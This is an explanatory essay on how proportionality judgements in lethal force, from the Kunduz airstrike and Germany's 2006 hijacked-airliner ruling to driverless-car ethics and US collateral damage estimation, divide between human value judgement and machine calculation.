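# Human judgement and machine calculation in decisions to kill

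## What a person weighs before using lethal force

Lethal force in war often kills people other than its target. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, allows an attack on a military target even when the attacker expects civilians to die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with what the attack is meant to achieve. Traditionally, a commander, a pilot or a minister makes that comparison. Armed forces now also use software to find targets and estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, and some weapons can fire without a further human command. How much of the decision a machine could take over depends on what the decision involves.

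### The tankers at Kunduz

In the early hours of 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, a German officer in northern Afghanistan, had to decide whether to bomb two fuel tankers. Taliban fighters had hijacked the tankers, which then got stuck on a river sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base, according to DW's *German probe to Kunduz airstrike was adequate, rules court*. Civilians, including children, had gathered there to siphon off fuel. Klein ordered the strike. US jets dropped two 500-pound bombs, according to *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* by ECCHR, a human rights organisation critical of the German investigation.

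*Hanan v Germany and the extraterritorial application of the ECHR* (Regulating for Globalization, 2021) notes that nobody established the total number of victims. DW puts it at around 100. The legal scholar Julia Geneuss, in *Criminal Responsibility for the 2009 "Kunduz Airstrike"*, gives a figure of up to 142, most of them civilians. A Mr Hanan lost two sons, aged twelve and eight, and took the case through the German courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

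Klein's decision involved three questions. The first, whether the tankers and the people around them were a military target, was a question of fact. The second, how many bystanders the bombs would probably kill, called for a prediction, which events could show to be good or bad. The third, whether that number was too high for what the strike would gain, required a value judgement that no later event could confirm or refute.

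German federal prosecutors, who closed the case against Klein in April 2010, dealt with the prediction and the value judgement separately. On the prediction, DW reported that they found neither Klein nor the officers with him could have known that civilians were still at the site, and that they could assume only insurgents were present. On the value judgement, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on an expert meeting, the prosecutor held that even if the officers had expected dozens of civilian casualties, the attack would not have been "out of proportion" to the destruction of the tankers and the death of high-level Taliban. A better camera over the sandbank might have overturned the finding about what the officers knew, but it would not have changed the judgement about proportion, because the prosecutor had already assumed dozens of casualties.

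### The proportionality rule

The words "out of proportion" refer to the proportionality rule, which states wrote down in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but proportionality is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

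"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to predictions made before the attack, so the actual death toll, high or low, does not by itself prove whether the attacker obeyed the rule. "Incidental" limits the rule to harm that comes as a side effect, since article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians as such, whatever the gain.

Article 57 turns the rule into duties for the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and these duties correspond fairly closely to the questions at Kunduz. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, which requires predicting it. They must not launch an attack whose expected harm would be excessive. An attack can therefore break the law even if its harm is not excessive, when a smaller bomb or a later hour would have achieved the same result with fewer deaths.

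Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the pilot saw the train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. The pilot then circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge, and the second bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, noted a technical report disputing NATO's account of the timing, but concluded that no incident in the campaign required investigation. Whatever the timing of the first bomb, the pilot decided to fire the second after the train had been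 hit.

The Protocol does not define "excessive". The ICRC's experts traced the word to a professor, Kalshoven, who suggested it at the diplomatic conference when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate"; the delegates kept it without much discussion. Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the treaties leave key terms undefined and that courts have done little to explain them. Military manuals mostly offer easy cases. A farmer ploughing next to an ammunition dump does not make the dump immune, and a single sniper does not justify bombarding a village. Israel's High Court came a little closer to the hard cases. It held that soldiers may shoot at a sniper on his porch even if they hit a civilian too, but that bombing the building from the air would go too far if it harmed scores of residents and passers-by. The court did not specify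 how much civilian harm between those two examples would be excessive.

### The reasonable commander

The ICTY committee addressed that gap. It conceded that nobody can easily weigh the value of innocent lives against the capture of a military objective. It said the law had left open what relative values to assign, what to count, over what time and area to count it, and how far a commander must endanger his own troops to spare civilians. It proposed leaving the relative values to the "reasonable military commander". The standard is what a competent commander acting in good faith would have decided with the information available at the time.

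The ICRC reports that judges at the same tribunal described the test similarly in the *Galić* case. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

Lawyers call this an objective standard because a commander's sincerity is not enough to meet it. A commander who honestly thought a strike proportionate still fails the test if no competent colleague would have thought so, or if he ignored intelligence he had. But the imagined colleague is still a person with training, experience and values, and has no legal formula to apply. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol refers to a "fairly broad margin of judgement". The ICTY committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage and civilian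 injury in the same way, and it doubted that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. Two officers can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both stay within the law.

Experts still argue over how to describe this mixture. At the ICRC's meeting, one participant held that the standard is inherently subjective, and another objected that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation. Others have suggested, as a compromise, that the estimates of advantage and harm are subjective but the judgement of whether the harm is excessive is objective. Experts also disagree about the threshold. When Wright put the question to a panel at a US Army legal course in 2007, the answers ranged from "shock the conscience" down to "unreasonable". The standard seems to work best as an outer limit. It can rule out a decision that no competent officer would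 defend, but it gives much less help in choosing between two defensible ones, and anyone programming a machine to make that choice would need that help.

### Rational choice and the exchange rate

In decision theory, a rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, given a person's beliefs and ranking of outcomes. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

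In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit this pattern. Four conditions suffice:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers waiting to bombing, and bombing to withdrawing, also prefers waiting to withdrawing.
- **Continuity:** if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
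- **Independence:** adding the same chance of some further outcome to two options does not reverse the order between them.

These conditions constrain how preferences fit together but leave their content open. A commander who gives no weight to civilians on the enemy's side can meet all four, and so can one who would give up almost any military gain to save a single child. David Hume made the same point in 1739 when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A choice can therefore be rational in this sense and still be morally appalling, or at least open to serious moral dispute. Some people would reject the completeness condition itself because they hold that lives and military gains are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both.

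Suppose that a planner does accept a common scale. She values the death of an enemy commander at 10 units. Intelligence gives a 0.7 chance that he is in a certain building, and she expects a bomb to kill 4 civilians whether he is there or not. Let *w* stand for the exchange rate, the weight that her decision rule gives to one civilian death relative to one unit of military gain. If holding fire counts as zero, then

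expected value of the strike = (0.7 × 10) − (4 × *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

The result is positive only if *w* is below 1.75. With a weight of 1, the strike is worth 3 units, so the rational choice is to bomb. With a weight of 2, it is worth minus 1, so the rational choice is to hold fire. Planners who use these two weights reach opposite decisions, though neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic. The ratio between the values doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of units, and at a weight of 1.75 one civilian death counts for 17.5 per cent as much as the enemy commander's death.

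Better intelligence changes the sum as follows.

| What the planner believes | Expected value | Positive only if *w* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 chance that the target is present, 4 deaths | 7 − 4*w* | below 1.75 |
| Target certainly present, 4 deaths | 10 − 4*w* | below 2.5 |
| 0.7 chance that the target is present, 8 deaths | 7 − 8*w* | below 0.875 |
| Target certainly absent, 4 deaths | −4*w* | below zero |

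Information from sensors and analysts can change which row applies, but it can't determine *w*. Even with perfect information about the target and the civilians, the planner would still have to judge whether a death weighs more or less than 2.5 units. The 10 was also a judgement, though intelligence about the enemy commander's role can at least inform it.

Lawyers have suggested something similar. The ICRC's report mentions the view that a commander should weigh both the size and the likelihood of the advantage and the harm, as when a small but nearly certain gain stands against a less likely but much greater loss of life. The sum still simplifies the law. It treats four certain deaths as equal to a one-in-ten chance of forty, which a careful commander may well refuse to do. Under it, any strike with a total above zero should also go ahead, whereas the proportionality rule only forbids excessive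 harm and does not oblige anyone to attack.

Militaries already use calculation for much of their prediction of collateral damage, combining empirical data, probability, past observations and complex modelling. The ICRC considers that these tools lead to better-informed decisions, but they cannot give detailed guidance on when harm becomes excessive in every specific instance.

### Machines that fire and machines that advise

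An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander switches on and that then fires at any moving object in an area. It also includes Israel's Iron Dome, which finds incoming objects by radar and uses their direction and speed to determine whether to engage them. People may be able to watch and intervene, but they react far more slowly than the machine. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or options for a person who formally decides.

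Writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop". A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires, and a person on the loop supervises and can step in. With the person out of the loop, the weapon can fire without human action or supervision. *Warfare* concedes that the last two differ in degree, since even the sentry gun has an off switch. It may help more to ask when the person makes the judgement. Whoever switches on the sentry gun judges a whole class of situations in advance. An officer using a decision-support system judges each strike as it comes up, but chooses from options the software has selected and ranked.

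"Delegating the decision" to either kind of system can mean letting it set the exchange rate, apply a rate that people have set, or approve the resulting strike. A weapon might fire by itself but use an exchange rate that officers fixed months before. A decision-support system might rank targets by a rate that no officer chose, even though a person still gives the final approval.

### Blame, liability and accountability

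People who ask who is responsible for a death may mean moral blame, which falls on someone who did wrong without an adequate excuse. They may mean legal liability, which lets a court punish a person or order compensation. Or they may mean accountability, the obligation to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether or not one is morally to blame.

Klein was not held criminally liable. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the decision to end the proceedings met the constitutional requirements for an effective investigation. For the war crime of disproportionate attack, the statute of the International Criminal Court requires harm that is "clearly" excessive, a higher bar than the Protocol's "excessive". A state can break the proportionality rule even when no individual has committed a crime. The ICRC's experts gave the example of an army that puts a commander in a position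 beyond his expertise. His inexperience might lessen his own guilt, but it would not necessarily lessen the responsibility of the party that put him there.

The end of the criminal case did not settle moral blame. An officer may not know that civilians are present because he had no way to find out, or because he did not look hard enough, and only the first is a good excuse. ECCHR complained that investigators interviewed just four witnesses, none of them a victim or an eyewitness, and never adequately addressed whether Klein had taken sufficient precautions. When software contributes to the decision, everyone involved may have the excuse that they could not have known. The term "responsibility gap" refers to the worry that a machine will cause a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be blamed.

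Accountability came instead through a German parliamentary inquiry into the strike and through Mr Hanan's complaint, which required Germany to defend its investigation before the European Court of Human Rights in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). The judges found the investigation adequate and said the parliamentary inquiry had provided "a high level of public scrutiny".

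## Germany's 2006 judgment on shooting down a hijacked airliner

Three years before the Kunduz strike, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a statute could not permit the state to kill innocent people, however many others that would save. The case arose in peacetime, from a law about hijacked aircraft, so the proportionality rule did not apply.

### What the law allowed

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* begins with two events that led to the law. The first was the attack on the United States on 11 September 2001. In the second, on 5 January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The city centre was evacuated and two fighter jets were sent up. After about half an hour, the authorities realised that he was confused and acting alone. He landed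 and did not resist arrest.

Parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act, which came into force in January 2005. The armed forces first had to observe a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, they could force it off course or make it land, threaten force and fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed them to shoot at the aircraft itself only if it had to be assumed from the circumstances that someone meant to use it to kill people, and only if nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister or a deputy from the cabinet could give the order.

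Six people challenged the section, arguing that it let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. They flew often, and the court agreed that it would be unreasonable to make them wait until they were aboard a hijacked plane before challenging the law.

The court declared section 14(3) void on two grounds. The first concerned the powers granted by Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which lets the armed forces help in a disaster but not with military weapons. When a disaster affects several federal states, the whole cabinet must also make the decision, whereas the Act let one minister decide when time was short. The judges observed that time would nearly always be short, and thought this suggested that the government could not generally make such decisions in the way the constitution requires. This first ground was enough to void the entire section. The second ground, which concerned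 life and human dignity, applied only where innocent people were on board.

### The calculation the court refused

If every life counts equally, the rational choice is easy to work out. Suppose a hijacked airliner carries 100 innocent people towards a stadium, where it would kill 1,000 more. Let *p* be the probability that the hijackers will go through with the attack if the air force holds its fire, and suppose that everybody survives if they don't. Then

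expected deaths if the air force shoots = 100

expected deaths if it holds fire = *p* × 1,100

Shooting leads to fewer expected deaths whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the attack is certain, the people on board die either way, and shooting saves 1,000 others. Section 14(3) required much more certainty than a 9 per cent suspicion, but the court still rejected it.

The Basic Law allows Parliament to limit the right to life by statute, so the judges did not rule out all killing by the state. But a statute that permits killing must still respect human dignity, which article 1(1) protects and which the state may not trade off against anything else. Respecting dignity means partly that the state may not turn a person into a "mere object". The court thought the passengers and crew would be treated as objects twice, first by the hijackers, who had taken away their control over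 their own lives, and then by the state in its operation to rescue others. They could neither escape nor influence the order to shoot, and they would be "killed as a means to save others".

That last phrase is open to question. The passengers' deaths do not help the air force, which could shoot down an empty plane just as easily. Philosophers who distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm would probably call these deaths a side effect, comparable to "incidental" harm to civilians in the law of war. The court's better point is that the state would decide, without consulting the passengers, that their lives must give way. The court also described these operations as "outside of a state of war", so the judgment does not condemn every military strike that kills bystanders.

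The court insisted that all lives have equal value, and many people would take that as a reason to count them. John Taurek argued in 1977 that it is not, because each person loses only one life and no one suffers the sum of a thousand deaths. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon replied that if a rescuer can save either one person or two and treats the choice as a tie, the second person's presence has made no difference to the decision, which hardly treats her as an equal. Their reply seems right for a lifeboat that can reach only one of two groups. But it concerns whom to rescue, so someone who accepts it can still deny that the state may kill the smaller group.

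### An aircraft with only attackers on board

The court saw no objection on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one that carries only people who mean to use it as a weapon. Such people choose their own actions, so holding them to the consequences treats them as responsible human beings. They can also avoid being shot down at any moment by giving up the plan.

The passengers also bear the risk that the state is wrong about the hijacker's intentions. A hijacker who does not intend to crash the aircraft can respond to a warning shot by turning away or landing, but the passengers cannot correct the state's mistake this way.

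Once it had settled the question of dignity, the court weighed the interests in the usual way. It found that saving lives is important enough to justify killing the attackers, that no milder means would work as well, and that the attackers' own conduct weakens their claim. It still required the minister to consider people under the flight path, and noted evidence that the air force should not fire when debris would certainly injure people in a densely populated area. The court therefore accepted weighing as a method, but not for the lives of people who did nothing to cause the danger.

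### Doomed passengers and a state that stands by

The court rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long he has left to live and because the minister cannot know that they are doomed. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told the judges that even in ideal weather an interceptor's crew would learn little, and that the hijackers' aims would usually remain guesswork until the end. An organisation of cabin crew added that messages passed from cabin to cockpit to ground are prone to error, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The passengers might also fight back, which may be why the fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001 crashed before reaching any target.

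Better technology could weaken the second answer, since the minister might have learned much more from a camera in the cabin and a secure link to the ground. The first answer would hold even with perfect information, but it is harder to accept, because a passenger with ten minutes to live would lose far less time by being killed than a child in the stadium would. The court held that the state may not make that comparison. A critic can agree that the passenger and the child have equal dignity and still wonder why equal dignity should require a thousand more deaths.

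Some defenders of the law had suggested that people who board a plane consent to the risk of the state shooting it down. The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the idea that hostages become part of the weapon. It left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves when an attack threatens the state's existence, because the Act was not limited to such attacks and also covered those by ordinary criminals and mentally unstable people.

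The court accepted that people on the ground also have rights and that the state has a duty to protect them, but said this duty leaves the government a wide choice of means, all of which must be constitutional. Josef Isensee, a constitutional lawyer and one of the judgment's harshest critics, objected that the judges had considered only the dignity of the people on the plane and had in effect promised hijackers safe passage. The court's position makes more sense if the duty not to kill differs in kind from the duty to protect. A state can always refrain from killing innocent people, even when it cannot save everyone. Lepsius, summarising the ruling for English-speaking lawyers, emphasised the "deliberate death" of innocent people.

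But refusing to shoot is also a decision. The Christian Democrat politician Clemens Binninger warned after the judgment that Germany might have to watch an aircraft fly into a building, according to *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*, a report by the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. He was questioning the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known defence of that distinction in 1967, when she argued that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. On her view, a minister who shoots breaks the stronger duty to fulfil the weaker one. The court reasoned similarly when it said that, by shooting, the state would not only deny the passengers protection but would itself attack their lives.

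Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, showed that Foot's rule could not be the whole explanation. Most people find it acceptable for a bystander to divert a runaway tram from five people onto one, even though the bystander kills in order to help. They also think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the tram, although the numbers are the same. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that this puzzle was the original "trolley problem" and that the conflicting reactions remain difficult to explain. Shooting down the airliner resembles both cases, since the air force destroys the threat itself but does so by firing on the people inside it. Unlike a bystander, the state owes protection to everyone involved, so it has to justify holding fire as well as shooting. The court's justification will mostly convince people who already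 believe that killing is worse than letting die.

### From the airliner to the driverless car

The judges left open how the criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. German criminal lawyers had discussed such emergencies for decades. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. A court can excuse one person afterwards without telling everyone to do the same. Software makes this harder because someone has to write the instruction before the emergency.

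Germany's transport minister put that problem to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge. Its report describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and probably kill the children. A programmer who makes that choice in advance may choose well, but would be a stranger deciding about the driver's life without knowing the situation.

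The Commission tried to define which parts of such a decision a programmer may settle. Its seventh rule requires manufacturers to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Under the eighth, genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend too much on the particular situation to be standardised or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. The Commission explained that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and that such a judgement, made after the event, cannot readily be turned into a rule set in advance. The ninth rule bans any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and people who create the risks of traffic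 must not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them.

The Commission reconciled the apparent contradiction between banning offsetting and permitting programming that reduces injuries by distinguishing lowering everyone's risk in advance from choosing identified victims. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody yet knows who those few will be.

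Suppose a city of one million people has ten unavoidable collisions a year. In each, a car can stay on course and kill three people, or swerve and kill one. Always swerving would cut deaths from 30 to 10 a year. Whether it would lower everyone's risk depends on who tends to be standing in each path.

| Who is at risk | Yearly risk if cars stay on course | Yearly risk if cars swerve |
|---|---|---|
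| One million people, all equally likely to be in either position | 30 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 100,000 cyclists, always alone | none | 100 in a million |
| The other 900,000, always in groups of three | about 33 in a million | none |

In the first row, each person has a selfish reason to accept the rule. The other two rows describe a divided city, where the same rule saves the same number of lives but shifts all the danger onto the cyclists. The Commission's argument applies only to the first row, because it requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Real traffic is probably somewhere between the first row and the divided city.

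A member of the Commission used the same distinction to explain why its position did not contradict the judgment. In an interview in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, he said that the hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas a car's programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. But Parliament didn't know who the victims would be either when it passed section 14(3). Many people both fly and sit in stadiums. If ministers could identify real attacks without error, a shoot-down law would lower the risk to people on the ground and leave passengers no worse off, since they would die in any case. False alarms, however, would add a risk of death that falls only on people in planes. And once a car's sensors have detected three pedestrians on one side and one on the other, those pedestrians are particular people,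 just as the passengers are.

Kirchmair gives a more convincing reason to treat the two cases differently. Shooting down an airliner makes the death of everyone on board practically certain, while a car's software compares probabilities of a collision and of serious injury. He adds that present technology cannot reliably predict who would survive. This difference in certainty is real, but it is one of degree and shrinks as predictions improve.

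The Commission declared that killing by automated vehicles is always wrong and that nobody is obliged to sacrifice his life for others. It then said that the answer might need to be different when several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible, and admitted that its members could not agree. Kirchmair calls the result confusing, but it does show that the disagreement is over whether steering a car that must hit someone counts as killing the smaller group or rescuing the larger one.

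### What the statute left to the manufacturers

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 adopted only some of these rules. Section 1e requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

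The Act neither bans offsetting victims against one another nor requires saving the greater number. In the bill behind the Act, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government explained that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete. It preferred a general framework for programmers, within the limits set by human dignity and the right to life. A 2022 decree added a rule that a vehicle may not put its occupants' safety above that of other people in traffic.

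Kirchmair objects that this leaves manufacturers a great deal of freedom. A car can't follow an instruction to "reduce harm" until someone has specified how to compare, say, a small chance of killing two people with a large chance of injuring one. If the legislature doesn't specify this, an engineer will. He thinks the law should set the numbers for such comparisons, and that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights would not forbid programming that saves the greater number. He also cites the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people, in which most respondents preferred to save the larger group. But he warns against basing a programming rule directly on a survey, since small changes to a scenario can reverse people's answers.

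The Act also requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person so that responsibility rests with an individual and not only an organisation. The supervisor can switch off the autonomous driving function or approve a manoeuvre but need not watch the vehicle constantly. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state.

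### Does an autonomous weapon violate its victim's dignity?

Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine that selects and kills people treats them as objects. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that even if such weapons obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In later work he argued that the target becomes a data point in a calculation and has no one to ask for mercy.

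Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, had given the argument a more legal form in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He began from the principle that killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether the particular death is justified. Doing so requires understanding what a human life is worth and recognising when a rule doesn't fit the case. Asaro argued that machines can't do this because they only apply rules or statistical patterns, so killing by machine is arbitrary even when the target is lawful. He compared this to a criminal trial, where a defendant could reasonably object to an automated verdict even if the software was usually right.

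The 2006 judgment gives this argument less support than its language suggests. Under section 14(3), a human minister would have considered the case and given the order, yet the court still found that this would violate the passengers' dignity. Human deliberation is therefore not enough to make a killing respectful, and the court did not say that it is always necessary. It held that shooting attackers respects them as responsible people because they chose their course and could abandon it. A weapon that fired only at such people, and gave them a real chance to stop, might pass that part of the test. A conscript asleep in a barracks has no such chance, whether a machine or a human pilot bombs it.

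Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher whom the driving Commission had also consulted, made this comparison with ordinary weapons central to his reply. In a 2016 essay he warned against stretching the idea of dignity too far, and argued that it makes no moral difference to the victim whether a crewed or an uncrewed system drops the bomb. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates doesn't see the people it kills or consider them individually. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has raised similar doubts about whether death by conventional weapons is any more dignified.

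Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone chose to fire that shell at that place and time. With an autonomous weapon, a commander may approve an area and a type of target hours earlier, and no one decides on the particular strike. How much this differs from firing a shell depends on how much the commander knows and how long the weapon runs. A missile that searches a small patch of sea for a warship for two minutes is closer to the shell than to a sentry gun left on for a month. A landmine can involve less human judgement than either, though it contains hardly any software. The objection seems to apply to some uses of autonomous weapons and to some older weapons, rather than to autonomy as such.

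In 2019, Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who supports restrictions on autonomous weapons, found that writers use "dignity" in several incompatible senses and that critics have answers to many of the arguments built on it. She thought campaigners should not rely on dignity alone when they can also argue that the machines cannot tell civilians from fighters and could make wars more frequent.

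The driving Commission's distinction also applies to Heyns's concession about saving lives on average. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than a human crew attacking the same targets, each civilian nearby would be safer in advance and would have reason to prefer it. But the comparison with vaccination fails when the same reasoning is used to decide how many civilian deaths a military gain justifies. Road users share both the danger and the benefit of the programming, whereas civilians near an enemy headquarters bear the danger while the side bombing them gets the military gain.

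## Limits on civilian deaths in US targeting, and how far experts disagree

The German court ruled that a statute may not weigh innocent lives against one another in peacetime. In war, US forces have long used numbers in such choices. Before a planned air strike, analysts estimate how many civilians it will hurt. For about fifteen years, commanders also needed a superior's approval if the estimate exceeded a set number, called the casualty threshold. Officers and lawyers disagree about whether the threshold ever answered the question that the law leaves to the reasonable commander, namely how many civilian deaths are too many.

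### From hamlet grades to casualty estimates

Managing war by numbers became notorious in Vietnam. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, US advisers reported on enemy presence and government control in thousands of villages, and a computer turned their answers into grades. Many of the answers were subjective and some officials manipulated them, so a village's grade could improve even if conditions there had not. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, for measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant.

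The term "collateral damage", for unintended harm to civilians and their property, dates from the same era. Early estimates dealt mainly with buildings, and later ones with people. After 2001, armed drones changed who took part in the decision. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told the trade publication Defense Daily that proportionality had largely been a judgement call for the commander, and sometimes for the pilot. Drone video let lawyers and staff officers watch the same scene and argue about it. In his view, the lawyers then tried to quantify the moral question because they finally had time to.

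### How US forces estimate the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction for all US forces, bases the method on five questions. Is the target positively identified as military? Are there civilians or protected objects within the weapon's range? Could another weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill? Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

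The analyst works through up to five levels. A "low" result normally ends the process, while a "high" one leads to the next level.

| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether any civilian objects lie within a zone wide enough for almost every conventional US weapon |
| 2 | Whether any lie within the smaller zone for guided weapons |
| 3 | Whether a particular warhead and fuze would shrink the zone enough |
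| 4 | Whether nearby buildings would withstand a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many casualties to expect when some harm seems unavoidable |

The size of each zone depends on how far the blast or fragments reach and how far the weapon tends to miss. For the first three levels, the edge is where a person standing in the open, in summer clothes, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or lethal wound. A strike rated "low" can therefore still harm people. If twenty people stood just outside the line, nearly two might be badly hurt or killed, and the analyst would not have had to estimate any casualties.

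Planners can reduce the harm in five main ways, most of which have a cost:

- A delayed fuze buries the bomb before it explodes, which absorbs fragments but throws debris out of the crater.
- An explosion in the air spares buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors.
- A different direction of attack helps because bombs tend to land beyond the aim point and do most of their damage forwards.
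- Existing walls or buildings may shield civilians.
- Moving the aim point may spare a nearby house, but may also spare the target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that each added restriction can raise the risk to the mission and to US forces. Planners make a value judgement about how much of that risk to accept before anyone counts the civilians at risk.

At level 5 the analyst uses a formula for each affected building:

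casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

Regional tables estimate how many people will be in a home, school or hospital by day, by night and during special events. A building's casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the danger zone, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

Suppose that 10,000 square feet of an apartment block lie in the outer half, and that the table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night. The estimate is 2.5 casualties by day, which the analyst rounds up to 3, and 10 by night. If the aim point moves slightly and a corner of the block falls in the inner half, the estimates rise to about 10 and 40. With a threshold of 5, a rule in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) would let the original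 plan pass as "low" if the aircraft attacked only by day. In this example the threshold does some good, since it gives planners a reason to attack when fewer people are at home.

The result is less exact than it looks. The 2009 instruction warns analysts never to present it as an expected "casualty count". The method leaves out weapon malfunctions and people whose presence can't be predicted, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also can't correct the misidentification of a target, which the instruction says causes most collateral damage incidents.

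A correctly identified target can contain civilians the attacker doesn't know about. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on two snipers in a building in Mosul. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives planted by the Islamic State group, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and would not have approved it if he had. The failure was in predicting civilian deaths, so a different limit on them would not have helped.

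The forces also do not routinely check how accurate their predictions are. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures, and that the Pentagon had not compared predicted deaths with actual deaths in the more than twenty years he had followed the subject. A Pentagon spokesman replied that many factors affect civilian casualties, so it was generally impractical to isolate how well a particular estimation tool worked. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. Unless predicted and actual deaths are compared, a commander who keeps predicted deaths under a threshold of 5 cannot know whether such strikes usually kill two people or twenty.

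### Where the thresholds came from

The military called the threshold the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If estimated casualties exceeded it, the regional commander had to send the target to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. The estimate included injuries as well as deaths, although officials and reporters often describe the thresholds as limits on deaths.

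Accounts differ on when US forces introduced these limits. Some give 2011, but the instruction of February 2009 already defines the term and calls the threshold the "primary decision aid" at level 5. That instruction replaced a manual from 2007, so the term may be older. US forces used a limit of 30 civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003, so the practice predates both documents.

Gersten traces the idea to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer objected to a strike because the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Gersten says, the command responsible for the region held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. This is one participant's recollection, and he plainly thinks the lawyer was wrong.

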